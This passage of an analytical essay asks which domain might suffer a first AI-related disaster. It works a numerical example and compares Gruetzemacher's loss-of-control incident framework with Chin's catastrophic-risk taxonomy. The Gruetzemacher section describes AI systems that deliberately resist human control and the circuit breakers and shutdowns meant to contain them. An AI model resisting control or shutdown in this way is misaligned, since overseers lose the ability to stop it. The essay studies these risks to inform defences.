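One counterargument AI Impacts lists to its own case is that AI will probably speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them, as well as the dangers themselves. If the dangers and the response both became ten times as fast, the number of doublings before the response would stay the same. Hugging Face used its own AI for much of the work of detecting and analysing the attack.

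Some evidence suggests that attackers are gaining more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes an unpublished Anthropic blog post, obtained by *Fortune*, about the company's Mythos model. The post warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders". Anthropic has a reason to present its own product as powerful. But according to Big Technology, people who work in security named one month "Black October" after AI uncovered flaws faster than many of them could install fixes.

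AI speeds up some parts of a response more than others. It can read logs and write a fix in minutes, but a hospital still has to test the fix on its scanners, and a household still has to replace its router. Attackers don't need permission in the same way, so AI is likely to help defenders most in organisations that have already decided what their software may do without human approval.

AI Impacts also points out that its argument would support concern about many technologies and may not predict which ones deserve it. Computers were trading far faster than people can react long before language models existed, and power grids have always failed within seconds, but neither has caused a worldwide disaster. This is a fair objection to treating speed as a sufficient cause. AI Impacts also says the burden of proof should be high for something as rare as humanity's destruction. That matters less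 for the claim about a first disaster, since disasters of the kind the OECD describes happen fairly often.

### Frequent triggers and rare ones

Even if harm in fast domains more often spreads faster than people can stop it, a domain's rate of disasters also depends on the number of triggers and the share of failures that grow large. Comparing the rates of two domains gives the chance that one fails first.

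Suppose a fast domain has 1,000 triggers a year. Its automatic stops work well and miss only one in 1,000, so one failure a year goes uncontained. Most of these run out of targets, and one in 50 becomes a disaster. The expected rate is

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.02 disasters a year,

or one every 50 years.

A slow domain has one trigger every two years. People contain only half of them, and one in five of the rest becomes a disaster. The rate is

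0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05 disasters a year,

or one every 20 years.

The fast domain has 2,000 times as many triggers and four times as many uncontained failures, but the slow domain is more likely to have the first disaster. If the rates stay constant and the domains are independent, the chance that the slow domain is first is its share of the total rate:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.02) ≈ 71%.

Small changes can reverse this result. If AI makes the fast domain's stops miss one failure in 200 instead of one in 1,000, that domain's rate rises to 0.1 disasters a year, and the probability that it has the first disaster rises to 67%. Five times as many triggers would have the same effect. Since nobody knows the real numbers for either domain, the example can't show which will fail first, but it shows that a count of incidents is a poor guide to the answer.

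Speed also makes the fast domain more likely to fail first because its disasters take less time to develop. A worm released in the morning could be a disaster by the afternoon, whereas an outbreak that began the same day might take months to become one. This difference rarely matters when disasters are decades apart, as in the example. It would matter more if AI made triggers common in both domains within the next few years.

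### Two frameworks that treat speed differently

Researchers who classify AI risks disagree about whether speed belongs in the classification. Gruetzemacher (2026) makes speed central in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, which covers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. He separates accidents from cases where an AI system deliberately resists people, and sorts the accidents by two factors. The first is how fast events move and how tightly the systems depend on each other. The second is entrenchment, or how deeply AI is built into infrastructure.

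- Cascade event (fast, little entrenchment): a feedback loop among AI systems outruns the people overseeing them. Gruetzemacher compares this to a flash crash.
- Emergent autonomous dynamics (fast, deep entrenchment): AI systems across several kinds of infrastructure reinforce each other's behaviour, which can look like a deliberate attack.
- Slow capture (slow, deep entrenchment): over years, people come to depend on AI and lose the skills and institutions they would need to take back control.
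- Sub-LOC (slow, little entrenchment; LOC stands for loss of control): oversight weakens, but people have a straightforward way to restore it.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers at the level of a single organisation, a country or the world, because accidental interactions between systems stop once the link between them is broken. For an AI system that resists, he recommends steps that people authorise one by one and keep in place until they have verified that the danger is over. He recommends choosing measures that do no more damage, roughly, than the incident itself.

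By this rule, automatic stops are least suitable where they might matter most. Halting one data centre by mistake does little harm, but cutting off a country's power by mistake could kill people, and Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are generally unsuitable for shutdowns that large. A fast accident in deeply entrenched systems may therefore need a stop that people are unwilling to automate. Speed without entrenchment is less dangerous, and slow capture could also go uncontained.

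Gruetzemacher leaves detection out of the framework and says that the response should work even if detection is poor. That claim is doubtful for circuit breakers, which can't act until they detect something, and late detection was the main failure in the Hugging Face attack. He acknowledges that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, leaves speed out. He compares six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. He describes each along seven dimensions:

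- whether anyone intends the harm
- whether it comes from an AI system's abilities or its failures
- whether people or AI systems cause it
- whether one agent or several are involved
- whether causes lead to effects in a straight line or through feedback
- whether the harm reaches outsiders
- whether it is a direct or an indirect effect

In this scheme, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks differ on only one of the seven dimensions. People cause the first, while people or AI systems could cause the second. The scheme is useful for deciding who should control access to a dangerous model, but it gives little help in deciding how quickly a response must work, because it treats an engineered pandemic and a computer worm as nearly the same. Chin mentions that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers high velocity and difficulty of reversal, and he accepts that his list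 may omit useful dimensions.

The two researchers disagree most clearly about the flash crash. Gruetzemacher uses flash crashes as a model of fast accidents with little entrenchment. Chin gives the 2010 crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because prices collapsed in minutes only after automated trading had spread through the market for years. (Chin's descriptions of gradual loss of control are inconsistent, since his text says that its competency and order vary, while his summary table lists it as competent and first-order.)

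Chin is right about the history. Gizmodo cites a 2009 study in which high-frequency firms accounted for 60–73% of American share trading, so they were already well entrenched. But the exchange could still pause its most important futures contract for five seconds with almost no disruption. The disruption a pause would cause is probably a better predictor of whether people can contain a failure than how much of the work AI does. A trading program that handles most of a market's orders may be easy to stop, while a program that balances a hospital's power supply may not be, even if it is the only AI system in the building.
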